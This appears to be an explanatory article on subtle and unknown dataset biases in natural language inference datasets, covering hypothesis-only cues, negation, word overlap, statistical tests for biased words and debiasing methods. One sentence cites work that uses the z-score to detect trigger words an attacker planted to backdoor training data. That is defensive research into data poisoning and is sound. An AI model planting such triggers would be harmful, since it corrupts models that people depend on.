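# Subtle and Unknown Dataset Biases in Large Pretrained Language Models

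## What is a dataset bias, and when is it subtle or unknown?

A dataset bias, or artifact, is a pattern in a labelled dataset that predicts the labels because of the way people made the dataset, and that may fail to predict them anywhere else. A language model trained on such data can score well by using the pattern instead of doing the task, and a decision rule of that kind is a shortcut. "Bias" has its statistical sense here. It can include prejudice, but sentence length or a stray "not" can be a dataset bias too. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, define it by a shift in probability: given the feature, the chance of each label is substantially different at test time from what it was in the training data. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

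Much of the research on these biases concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another (the hypothesis). For example, one premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" may or may not be true, so it is neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts the premise.

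Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, chose this example from a real dataset because each hypothesis shows how its writer came up with it. The entailed hypothesis replaces the woman and the men with a vaguer count of people, the neutral one adds a purpose, and the contradiction contains "not". Someone who hadn't read the premise could make a decent guess at all three labels.

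### How the sentences came to be written

The example comes from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw captions of photos without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Workers wrote well over 200 sentences each on average.

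For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave workers three example hypotheses: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), some puppies running to catch a stick (neutral), and the pets sitting on a couch (contradiction). Gururangan and colleagues later found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI, and that clauses of purpose or cause were disproportionately common in neutral hypotheses. They suspect that the example primed the workers.

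SNLI covers only photo captions, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a more varied successor, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government documents. The collection method was nearly the same as SNLI's. People again wrote one true, one possible and one false hypothesis for each premise, and the 387 writers averaged more than a thousand hypotheses each. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both datasets to evaluate large language models.

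Most individual pairs in SNLI are still labeled correctly. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the dataset, the majority label differed from the writer's own in only 6.8% of cases. The bias comes from a pattern across pairs, in which people tend to write certain kinds of sentences for certain labels.

### What the model learns from

Most of the models in this literature first go through pretraining, in which they learn from a very large body of unlabelled text, typically by predicting hidden words. BERT, which appears in many of these experiments, was pretrained this way. The models are trained on NLI data later, during fine-tuning, which is a shorter round of training on labelled examples. Researchers feed in the premise and the hypothesis as one joined text, the model outputs a score for each of the three labels, and training adjusts the model so that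 the correct label scores higher.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model based only on the label it outputs. If a crude rule gets most training pairs right, fine-tuning does little to replace it with a better one, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

### Three cues with names

A cue is any feature of an input that correlates with the label, whether or not using it is legitimate. NLI research has focused mostly on three cues.

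The broadest bias is hypothesis-only information, which is anything the hypothesis reveals about the label without the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a classifier on only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets. On six of the ten, it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Its accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI, where guessing gets 34.3%, and about 55% on MNLI.

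These percentages depend on the classifier. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words, and got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. *IndoNLI* (2021), which introduced an Indonesian dataset, cites about 62% for MNLI. Each figure is best read as a lower bound on how much of the dataset can be solved without the premise, because a better classifier might solve more.

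Negation words are one part of that hypothesis-only information, and researchers single them out because they are so predictive. In both datasets "no", "nobody", "never" and "nothing" signal contradiction, presumably because denying something is the quickest way to contradict it. (Another quick way is to put everyone to bed. "Sleeping" is a strong sign of contradiction in SNLI, since it rules out almost any activity in a photo.)

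Word overlap is different because it takes both sentences to compute. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 such pairs labeled entailment and 261 with another label, so the rule is right for about 89% of them. It fails when, for example, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

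### Weak, complex and unrecorded

The named cues are the easy cases. When people call other biases "subtle", they tend to conflate three properties that can vary separately: how strongly a cue correlates with the label, how complicated the cue is, and whether anybody has described it.

Strength is the simplest to measure. For a word *w* and a label *l*, Poliak and colleagues compute

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

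the share of hypotheses containing the word that carry the label. With three equally common labels, a word that reveals nothing scores about 0.33. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, lists such scores for pairs of adjacent words in SNLI. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times and the label is contradiction every time. "The man" occurs 31,938 times and the label is contradiction in 38% of cases.

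"The man" is a weak cue, but by those figures it accounts for roughly 1,500 more contradictions than chance would give, compared with roughly 1,190 for "nobody is". A weak cue that is common can matter as much in total as a strong one that is rare. Román Jaimes treats phrases like "the man" as noise and designed his ranking to push them down the list. That makes sense for finding phrases to repair one at a time, but it leaves a list of strong cues. Some researchers go to the other extreme and count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

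Complexity concerns the form of the cue. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched SNLI and MNLI for patterns of up to three words with gaps between them. Of the SNLI hypotheses that contain "outdoors", 78.8% are labelled entailment. For hypotheses with the pattern "A … … outdoors.", where any two words can fill the gap, the figure is 95.9%. On SNLI, a classifier that used only single words as features reached 60.2%, one that used the gapped patterns reached 64.4%, and fastText reached 67.2%. The patterns evidently capture something that single words miss, but they don't capture everything, possibly because Liu and colleagues kept only patterns that predict a label more than half the time, which excludes patterns such as "the man".

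Cues can also be more complicated. Of McCoy and colleagues' 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the overlap rule and add a second rule, answering "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation, instead of learning from these pairs that overlap is unreliable. To spot the second rule, a researcher would have to look at both sentences together and already suspect the overlap rule.

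Utama and colleagues call a bias unknown when the available information about it is too imprecise for existing correction methods to identify the affected examples. An unknown bias need not be weak or complex, and may involve only a single word. While reading through 1,000 confident errors of a small model for *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" in a hypothesis often went with a prediction of contradiction. They mentioned this in one sentence and left it for future work, without measuring how strongly such words correlate with the labels.

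Reading a small sample of the data is sometimes enough to reveal an unknown bias. In FN+, a dataset whose creators had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, Poliak and colleagues found few frequent words that predicted the label, yet the hypothesis-only classifier still did better than guessing. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found that bad replacements had made many of the non-entailed hypotheses ungrammatical. The classifier had apparently learned to use the bad grammar as a cue.

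Reading a model's errors doesn't always reveal their cause, though. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted a sample of errors by one of the best MNLI models of the time. They attributed 29% to word overlap and 13% to negation, but could find no cause for 26%. That is a large share, although an unexplained error doesn't prove an unknown bias.

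A subtle bias can be weak or complex, and the difference matters. An unknown bias is one that nobody has described well enough to test for.

### What the standard tests cover

The hypothesis-only classifier is the most common test. It can detect any cue in the hypothesis that the classifier can learn, including negation, but not word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small on SNLI twice and got 61.6% from hypotheses alone and 89.4% from both sentences. Because the hypothesis-only classifier tests the dataset, the 61.6% shows that a shortcut was available, but not how much the model trained on both sentences relied on it.

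A low score from a hypothesis-only model does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. In the Indonesian dataset, hypothesis-only models trained on lay writers' sentences did not do well on a test set written by experts. *IndoNLI* acknowledges that the experts may have left different artifacts, which the models could not have learned from the lay writers' sentences.

Hard test subsets give more direct evidence of how a full model behaves. Gururangan and colleagues ran their fastText classifier on the test data and labeled the examples it got right Easy and the rest Hard. They then tested ordinary NLI models, which receive both sentences, on each part. The best of the three models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part.

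Liu and colleagues used their list of patterns to build a stricter version, counting an example as hard only if every listed pattern in it points to a wrong label. In one hard example, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair" who wrangles his way through. The label is entailment, but "no" points to contradiction and "his way" points to neutral. BERT scored 98.2% on the easy examples and 71.2% on the hard ones.

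Both versions are limited to hypothesis-only cues that the fastText classifier or the pattern list detected. Some of the gap may also arise because the hard examples are simply more difficult. Hard examples can also have biases of their own. Gururangan and colleagues note that once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, "no" mostly appears with the other two labels, which creates a new cue in the opposite direction.

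Naik and colleagues tested negation and overlap more directly. They added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, which puts a "not" in each one without changing any label. The accuracy of the best model they tested fell from 74% to about 40%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Adding "and true is true" instead, which lowers the proportion of words the two sentences share, reduced accuracy to 47%. The odd phrasing probably doesn't explain the drop, since human annotators agreed with 91% of the labels in the overlap version.

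The best-known test for word overlap is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues. It is a challenge set, a test set built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. In each of its 30,000 template-made pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. HANS also separately tests two narrower forms of the word-overlap shortcut: assuming that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words, and assuming that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it.

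The four models McCoy and colleagues tested had done well on MNLI, but on HANS they answered "entailment" nearly every time and scored below 10% on most of the non-entailed pairs, where chance is 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Earlier work had found that the same BERT model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it most likely had the grammatical information but did not apply it to inference after fine-tuning on MNLI. Language experts scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76%, but their mistakes fell about equally on entailed and non-entailed pairs, whereas the overlap rule would produce mistakes only on non-entailed pairs.

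Sanh and colleagues report results on several of these tests for two models fine-tuned on MNLI, TinyBERT (4 million parameters) and BERT-base (110 million). The scores are percentages averaged over six runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong | MNLI hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |

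BERT-base still scores well below chance where the overlap rule fails, and its score there varied a good deal between runs. But it does far better than TinyBERT wherever a known shortcut would give the wrong answer. It may have learned more about entailment, or it may have picked up other cues that also work on these examples, such as a common phrase that appears slightly more often with one label or an unlisted pattern across both sentences. The scores would look the same in either case, so telling the two apart takes tests that don't require naming the cue first. A larger model that passed every test for a known shortcut could likewise have learned the task or moved to cues that the tests don't cover.

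## Why does almost every word in a large dataset predict the label?

A researcher can look for cues without naming them first by checking every word in a dataset against every label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) did this for SNLI, which has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words. It found far more words that predict a label than earlier methods would have picked out, including bland words such as "for", "to" and "there". The paper's explanation is that the people who create a dataset slightly favor certain words for certain labels. These preferences are hard to distinguish from chance in a small dataset, but even slight ones show up in a large dataset.

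### Tasks in which no single word should help

To say that a word predicts the label too well, one has to decide how well it ought to predict it. Gardner and colleagues decide on not at all. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single simple feature carries information about the label. Their theory uses two labels, 0 and 1, and features that are either present or absent, such as words. The definition is then

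p(label = 1 | word *i* is present) = 0.5

for every word *i*. With three equally common labels, as in SNLI, the figure is 1/3. All the information about the label lies in how the words combine.

The name comes from the idea of linguistic competence. Movie reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, so a classifier that relies on the word will do well on them. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and so reads the rest of the review. Gardner and colleagues therefore call even this correlation spurious, although one could object that the word is real evidence about the review. The assumption is less contentious for NLI, because few people think that "cat" or "sleeping" in a hypothesis should reveal whether an unseen premise entails it.

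Gardner and colleagues admit that the definition of a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They mostly use single words, so a dataset could meet their standard for every word and still have a bias in its phrases, its sentence lengths or the overlap between premise and hypothesis.

### How a slight preference skews the data

Gardner and colleagues model dataset writers' preferences as a tendency to discard certain examples. Suppose a writer draws examples at random from a source in which every word appears equally often with each of the two labels. If an example contains a certain word and has label 0, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws another. The writer keeps all other examples.

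Let the word be "amazing" and let label 0 mean a negative review. Of 1,000 draws that contain "amazing", about 500 are positive and 500 negative. If *r* is 0.1, the writer keeps all 500 positive reviews and about 450 of the negative ones. Of the 950 that remain, 52.6% are positive. The replacement draws go through the same process, so they don't change this proportion. In general,

p(positive | "amazing") = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)) = 1/(2 − *r*).

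With *r* = 0 the share is one half, and it rises to 1 as *r* approaches 1.

Gardner and colleagues derive this from the word's frequency in the source, *f*. The share of the finished dataset that has both the word and label 1 is *f*/(2 − *fr*), and the share that has the word with either label is (2*f* − *fr*)/(2 − *fr*). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(2 − *r*) again. Because *f* cancels, the same preference skews rare and common words by the same amount.

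Gardner and colleagues use this model as a rough description of the resulting dataset, not of how people actually write NLI examples. A worker who tends to think of a purpose when asked for something that might be true will write many neutral hypotheses containing "to". The dataset then looks much as it would if the worker had discarded some of the sentences containing "to" that had other labels.

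Hiring more writers only partly helps. If one writer likes to put "tall" in neutral sentences and another in contradictions, their preferences can cancel out. But preferences that all the writers share remain, and shared instructions, such as SNLI's with its example of puppies chasing a stick, tend to produce them.

### What changes as the dataset grows

A word can also correlate with a label by chance. Even if the writers have no preference, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label will rarely be exactly 50%, just as 100 coin flips rarely give exactly 50 heads. This error is typically about 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the word occurs. That is 5 percentage points for a word that occurs 100 times and half a point for one that occurs 10,000 times, so chance correlations shrink with more data.

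With *r* = 0.1, the skew from a writer's preference averages 2.6 points regardless of the dataset's size. This is hard to distinguish from noise when a word occurs 100 times, but it is about five times the typical error when the word occurs 10,000 times.

For a share with expected value *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which here equals (1 − *r*)/((2 − *r*)²*n*). Gardner and colleagues square the fraction (1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)² in their printed formula, apparently by mistake. This doesn't affect their argument, because the variance is inversely proportional to *n* either way, and their test for biased words doesn't use this formula.

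The test compares the observed share of a label, *p̂*, with the share *p*₀ that the word would have if it carried no information:

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

The score z is the deviation divided by the typical chance error, and *n* is the number of times the word occurs, not the number of examples in the dataset. Gardner and colleagues test about 28,000 words, so an ordinary significance level of 0.01 would flag around 280 by chance. They therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.01 by the number of tests. With this correction, a word must score about 4.96 to count as biased.

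The table applies the test to preferences of different strengths, for two labels.

| Chance of discarding, *r* | Resulting share of the favoured label | Occurrences at which z averages 4.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.9% | about 37 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | about 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 970,000 |

With 8,900 occurrences, the test would detect a preference of 0.1 only about half the time, because the observed share varies around its average. Detecting it 95% of the time would take roughly 16,000 occurrences.

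Almost every common word in a large dataset predicts the label, assuming that writers rarely use a word equally often with each label. Most words in any language are rare, though, so the claim doesn't hold for a whole vocabulary. With three labels, a word that occurs fewer than about 13 times can't reach a z-score of 4.96 even if every occurrence has the same label. A word that occurs 100 times needs about 57% of its occurrences to have the same label, and one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%.

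Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets will increasingly deviate from competency problems as they grow. The test detects more skews in a larger dataset, but the skews themselves don't get bigger. When they ran the test on a random 24% of the SNLI training data, far fewer words exceeded the test's threshold. The workers and their habits were the same, but z grows with the square root of *n*, so keeping 24% of the data roughly halves every score. A word that scored 8 on the full dataset would score about 4 on the sample and appear unbiased.

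This makes the number of flagged words a risky measure of dataset quality. In *CKBP v2* (2023), an evaluation set for judging statements of common-sense knowledge, the test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, which the creators call relatively few. They left out words with fewer than 20 occurrences and note that the flagged words are not frequent. The result is evidence against strong cues, but the test was unlikely to find weak ones.

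A dataset can stay under the line if its creators control the wording. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023), in *JAMP*, built a Japanese NLI dataset about time by filling templates with words from a dictionary. They ran the test while generating the data and changed the words and templates that stood out. In the finished training set, almost every word fell below the line, except a common past-tense form. Many words in an earlier dataset on temporal inference were above it. Controlling the wording also produced unnatural sentences, and they had to throw out about 40% of the test sentences for this reason, including "Charlie sucked ink."

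### Why earlier rankings missed "for" and "to"

Earlier studies, including the one by Gururangan and colleagues, ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word *w* and a label *l*, this is

PMI = log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) ).

The labels in SNLI are equally common, so the ranking depends only on p(*l* | *w*), not on how often the word occurs. A word that appears once, in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score for contradiction. Researchers had to choose an arbitrary minimum frequency to keep such words off their lists. Common words with a slight skew toward one label ended up far down the list.

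The two SNLI phrases from Román Jaimes show the difference between PMI and z-scores. "Nobody is", which occurs only in contradictions, has a PMI of about 1.10, using natural logarithms. "The man", which is far more common but only slightly skewed, has a PMI of about 0.13. Their z-scores are about 60 and 18, both far above the threshold. A phrase that occurred ten times, always in contradictions, would have the same PMI as "nobody is" but a z-score of only 4.5.

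Gardner and colleagues found that in SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z-scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. All three appear in the bamboo-seller example, where "to" and "for" are part of the added purpose and "there" is part of the vague headcount.

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to pairs of words, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT classifier. On SNLI, "for a" scored 63.6 for neutral, slightly higher than "no" for contradiction (62.7). The highest-scoring single word was "outside", at 102.2 for entailment. High word overlap scored 123.3, also for entailment.

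The predictions of the hypothesis-only classifier scored between 422 and 436. These scores are high partly because every example has a prediction, which makes *n* very large, but the classifier must also be combining many cues. Wu and colleagues then filtered SNLI by repeatedly rejecting examples that contained any of the most skewed features, which left only 127,000 of about 549,000 examples.

Some researchers prefer a list without very common words such as "for" and "to". Román Jaimes started with local mutual information, which weights PMI by frequency, and found only one explicit negation, "nobody is", among its top fifteen phrases for contradiction. He then replaced the frequency with its logarithm, and every phrase in the new top fifteen had a probability above 0.85. *No More Distractions* (2024) uses a statistic much like z but removes very common words, called stop words, before computing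 it. Both choices hide much of what Gardner and colleagues found.

The z-score can also find cues that someone planted on purpose. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses it to look for trigger words that an attacker inserted into training data to force a particular label.

A correlation with a high z is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be legitimate. Gardner and colleagues also ran the test on a grammar task, deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase belongs to "ate", and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to "spaghetti". The combination of "have" and "of" almost always had the same answer because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in modern English, so the researchers do not count this correlation as an artifact.

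### Datasets written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write the hypotheses instead of paying people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's workers had received and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier reached 72% accuracy on the human-written version and between 86% and 96% on the model-written versions.

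In the GPT-4 version, "to" and "for" strongly predict the neutral label. "To" appears 7,087 times, 85% of them in neutral examples, and "for" appears 5,791 times, 89% of them in neutral examples. By the formula above, both words have z-scores of around 90, in a dataset about a quarter the size of SNLI. In the human-written version, neither word reaches 80% neutral.

GPT-4 also often contradicted a caption by saying that the people in it were swimming. The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, and it appears in about a third of all the contradictions GPT-4 wrote. Proebsting and Poliak found that a simple classifier restricted to ten words could correctly label more than 60% of the hypotheses in each of the three model-written datasets. On the human-written data, a ten-word classifier did barely better than always guessing the same label.

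A single model wrote each of these datasets, so its word choices were not mixed with those of other writers. But some of the same patterns seem to appear in human writing. A BERT classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than its 72% on human-written test data. GPT-4 was probably not copying SNLI, since its hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises. The prompt may explain some of the patterns. Llama 2 used "Someone" 4,092 times, always in neutral hypotheses, and the prompt's neutral example contains that word.

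Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *FinNLI*, applied the z-test to hypotheses that Llama 3.1 70B wrote about sentences from company reports and earnings calls. "May" scored 94.7 for neutral and "might" scored 56.8. When asked for a statement that may or may not be true, the model apparently tended to write one with "may" in it. Magomere and colleagues then filtered the data with the method of Wu and colleagues, which lowered the highest score to 35.2, for word overlap and entailment. "No" still scored 30.6 for contradiction. Both scores are well above any usual threshold for significance.

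### Whether models use the slight skews

A correlation in the data matters less if it doesn't affect models' predictions. To test this, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned models single-word inputs. They took the words that occur at least 20 times in a dataset and assigned each to the label for which its z was highest. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability that the model gave to the word's label.

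On SNLI, the high-scoring words raised that probability by 14.7 percentage points more than the low-scoring words for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, an older entailment dataset about a hundredth the size, the gap for entailment was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. That fits their theory, but they also used a different model for each dataset, ALBERT-base for SNLI and RoBERTa-base for RTE.

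They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the word in a sentence. They used such inputs because swapping words in real sentences would have turned most of the sentences into nonsense. Both models are also small and date from 2019 and 2020.

The experiment shows that models learn word-level skews, but not how much of the effect comes from the slight ones, because the 50 words with the highest z include strong cues as well as weak ones. "Nobody" and "sleeping" have very high scores for contradiction and could account for much of the gap there. Neutral, where the top two words are "for" and "to", had the smallest gap of the three SNLI labels.

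The evidence is less direct for current models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on new sentence pairs that none could have seen in training. Two other models wrote the hypotheses, using MNLI's instructions for 168 pairs and instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for 148.

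Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted all the nouns and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. (With three labels, random guessing is right 33% of the time, so a model whose accuracy falls from 93% to 63% keeps half its advantage.) The models kept 50–75% on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the pairs without the cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, the order reversed, and the seven models tested kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the others.

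The reversal suggests that the advantage on MNLI-style pairs came from small grammatical words. But deleting everything except nouns and verbs removes "not" and "no" along with "for" and "to", so the result can't separate the effect of strong cues from that of weak ones. The two sets of pairs also differ in other ways, such as length, and most pairs had only one human annotator to check the label.

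With no words deleted, the eight models correctly labeled 93–98% of the pairs that lacked the cues. They can evidently make these inferences without the best-known cues, at least on fairly easy pairs. Deleting words shows what a model relies on when it lacks the information it needs, which may differ from what it relies on when the sentence is complete.

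## Which correlations are harmful and which are real evidence?

Adding an exclamation mark to the end of a movie review doesn't change whether the review is positive. Adding the word "not" often does, but its effect depends on the words around it, since "not good" is a complaint and "not bad" is mild praise. Either feature can correlate with the labels in a dataset, and the z-test would flag both if they occurred often enough. A model should ignore the exclamation mark, but it would misread many reviews if it also ignored "not".

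### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw this distinction with two probabilities borrowed from the study of causation. Both concern the true label of an example, not a model's prediction. Let Y(x) be the label an example would have if it contained the feature x, and Y(not x) the label it would have with something else in that place. For a label y, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

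PN = p( Y(not x) ≠ y | the example contains x and has label y )

PS = p( Y(x) = y | the example lacks x and has another label ).

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts.

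The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about a differential that compounds over time. Replacing "not" with another word removes the contradiction, so negation has a high probability of necessity (PN). A director's name in a review has a low PN and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), because changing or adding the name rarely affects the sentiment. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" has a high PS, because adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive.

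To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues masked features in 20 randomly chosen examples, had a language model replace them with other text, and decided the new labels themselves. The table combines these estimates with their reasoning about PS.

| Feature and label | PN | PS | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "!!" after a hypothesis, neutral | 0 | low | ignores it |
| Director's name, positive review | low | low | ignores it |
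| Negation word, contradiction | 0.8 | low | uses it with its context |
| Word overlap, entailment | 0.7 | low | uses it with its context |
| "The movie is brilliant", positive review | not estimated | high | mostly trusts it |

The PN figures are rough because they come from so few examples. The low PS for negation is debatable, since adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction. Adding it to a neutral hypothesis usually doesn't.

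Individual examples can also differ from the averages. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the pair is a contradiction with or without "not". If a review calls a movie about as good as *Titanic*, the name *Titanic* determines the sentiment.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this makes almost everything in language at least slightly spurious, because some context can override the effect of nearly any phrase. Being spurious in this sense is therefore not enough reason for a model to ignore a feature; whether it should depends on the feature's probability of necessity (PN).

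The purpose clause in SNLI's bamboo-seller example is also needed to make the hypothesis neutral. Without "to help provide for her family", the hypothesis would be "A woman is selling bamboo sticks", which the premise entails. The word "to" is therefore some real evidence for the neutral label, although the workers' habits probably exaggerate the link.

### When debiasing works

Debiasing means changing the training or the data to reduce a model's reliance on dataset biases. Joshi and colleagues argue that debiasing works differently for irrelevant features than for necessary ones. They tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on MNLI. Their irrelevant feature was a "!!" added to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were labeled neutral. Their main necessary feature was word overlap.

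In one experiment, researchers split the data by feature, balanced the labels within each group and trained on one group at a time. Whether the training examples had "!!" made little difference to accuracy on the other group. But models trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label during training.

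Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. For a high-overlap pair, a model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. The comparison with "!!" is somewhat uneven, because adding or removing "!!" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, while high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differ in many ways.

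Balancing the labels removes the only reason for a model to use an irrelevant feature. When a feature is necessary, balancing helps by giving more weight to rare combinations, such as double negatives, from which the model can learn how the feature interacts with its context. Joshi and colleagues warn that balancing may not be enough if the data contain too few of these combinations.

Another approach is to erase the feature from the model's internal representation. The method repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the feature and removes the direction the classifier relied on. After about 300 rounds, this had largely erased word overlap, but accuracy had fallen sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailed, which are the pairs debiasing is supposed to help. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

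They also measured how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the representation after debiasing. For overlap, the score rose from 3.5 to between 3.6 and 4.7 under all four methods, which fits their view that a model needs the feature. Debiasing evidently doesn't always make a model forget an irrelevant feature such as "!!". Two methods cut its score from 47.6 to 10.2 and 14.7, but the other two left it at 42.9 and 48.5.

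The distinction also makes results on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, harder to interpret. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS's non-entailed pairs but 93.6% on high-overlap, non-entailed pairs from MNLI. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences starting with "Probably", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. But the MNLI score may overstate the model's ability, because a model can get many of MNLI's exceptions to the overlap rule right just by detecting that only the premise has a negation.

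### Correlation without dependence, and the reverse

Joshi and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the label always depends on a feature but need not correlate with it. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers. The label is 1 if either the first two numbers match or the number 2 appears somewhere, but not both. Removing the 2 flips the label, yet the 2 can appear equally often with each label.

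Eisenstein (2022) examines the same issue in *Informativeness and Invariance* using a toy grammar for reviews. In a simplified version, each sentence has a subject ("The pizza" or "The sushi"), a verb ("is" or "isn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

The grammar first picks a subject and a sentiment together. Pizza with praise and sushi with criticism each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. It then picks the wording. A positive review uses "is delicious" with probability β₊ and otherwise "isn't disappointing". A negative review uses "is disappointing" with probability β₋ and otherwise "isn't delicious". This gives

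p(positive | "pizza") = (1 + α)/2

p(positive | "is") = β₊/(β₊ + β₋)

p(positive | "delicious") = β₊/(β₊ + 1 − β₋).

A word can therefore correlate with the sentiment in three ways. The subject correlates with it if reviewers prefer one food, so that α isn't zero. The verb correlates with it if reviewers use negation more often in one kind of review than the other, so that β₊ and β₋ differ. The adjective correlates with it unless β₊ equals 1 − β₋, which would require "delicious" to appear as often in complaints as in praise.

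Suppose α is 0.6, β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.7. Of 1,000 reviews, 500 are positive, of which 450 contain "is delicious" and 50 contain "isn't disappointing". Of the 500 negative reviews, 350 contain "is disappointing" and 150 contain "isn't delicious". The table compares these reviews with a balanced set in which α is 0 and both βs are 0.5.

| Word | Share positive, skewed set | Share positive, balanced set | Effect of swapping the word for its alternative |
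|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 80% | 50% | none |
| "is" | 56% | 50% | reverses the sentiment |
| "delicious" | 75% | 50% | reverses the sentiment |

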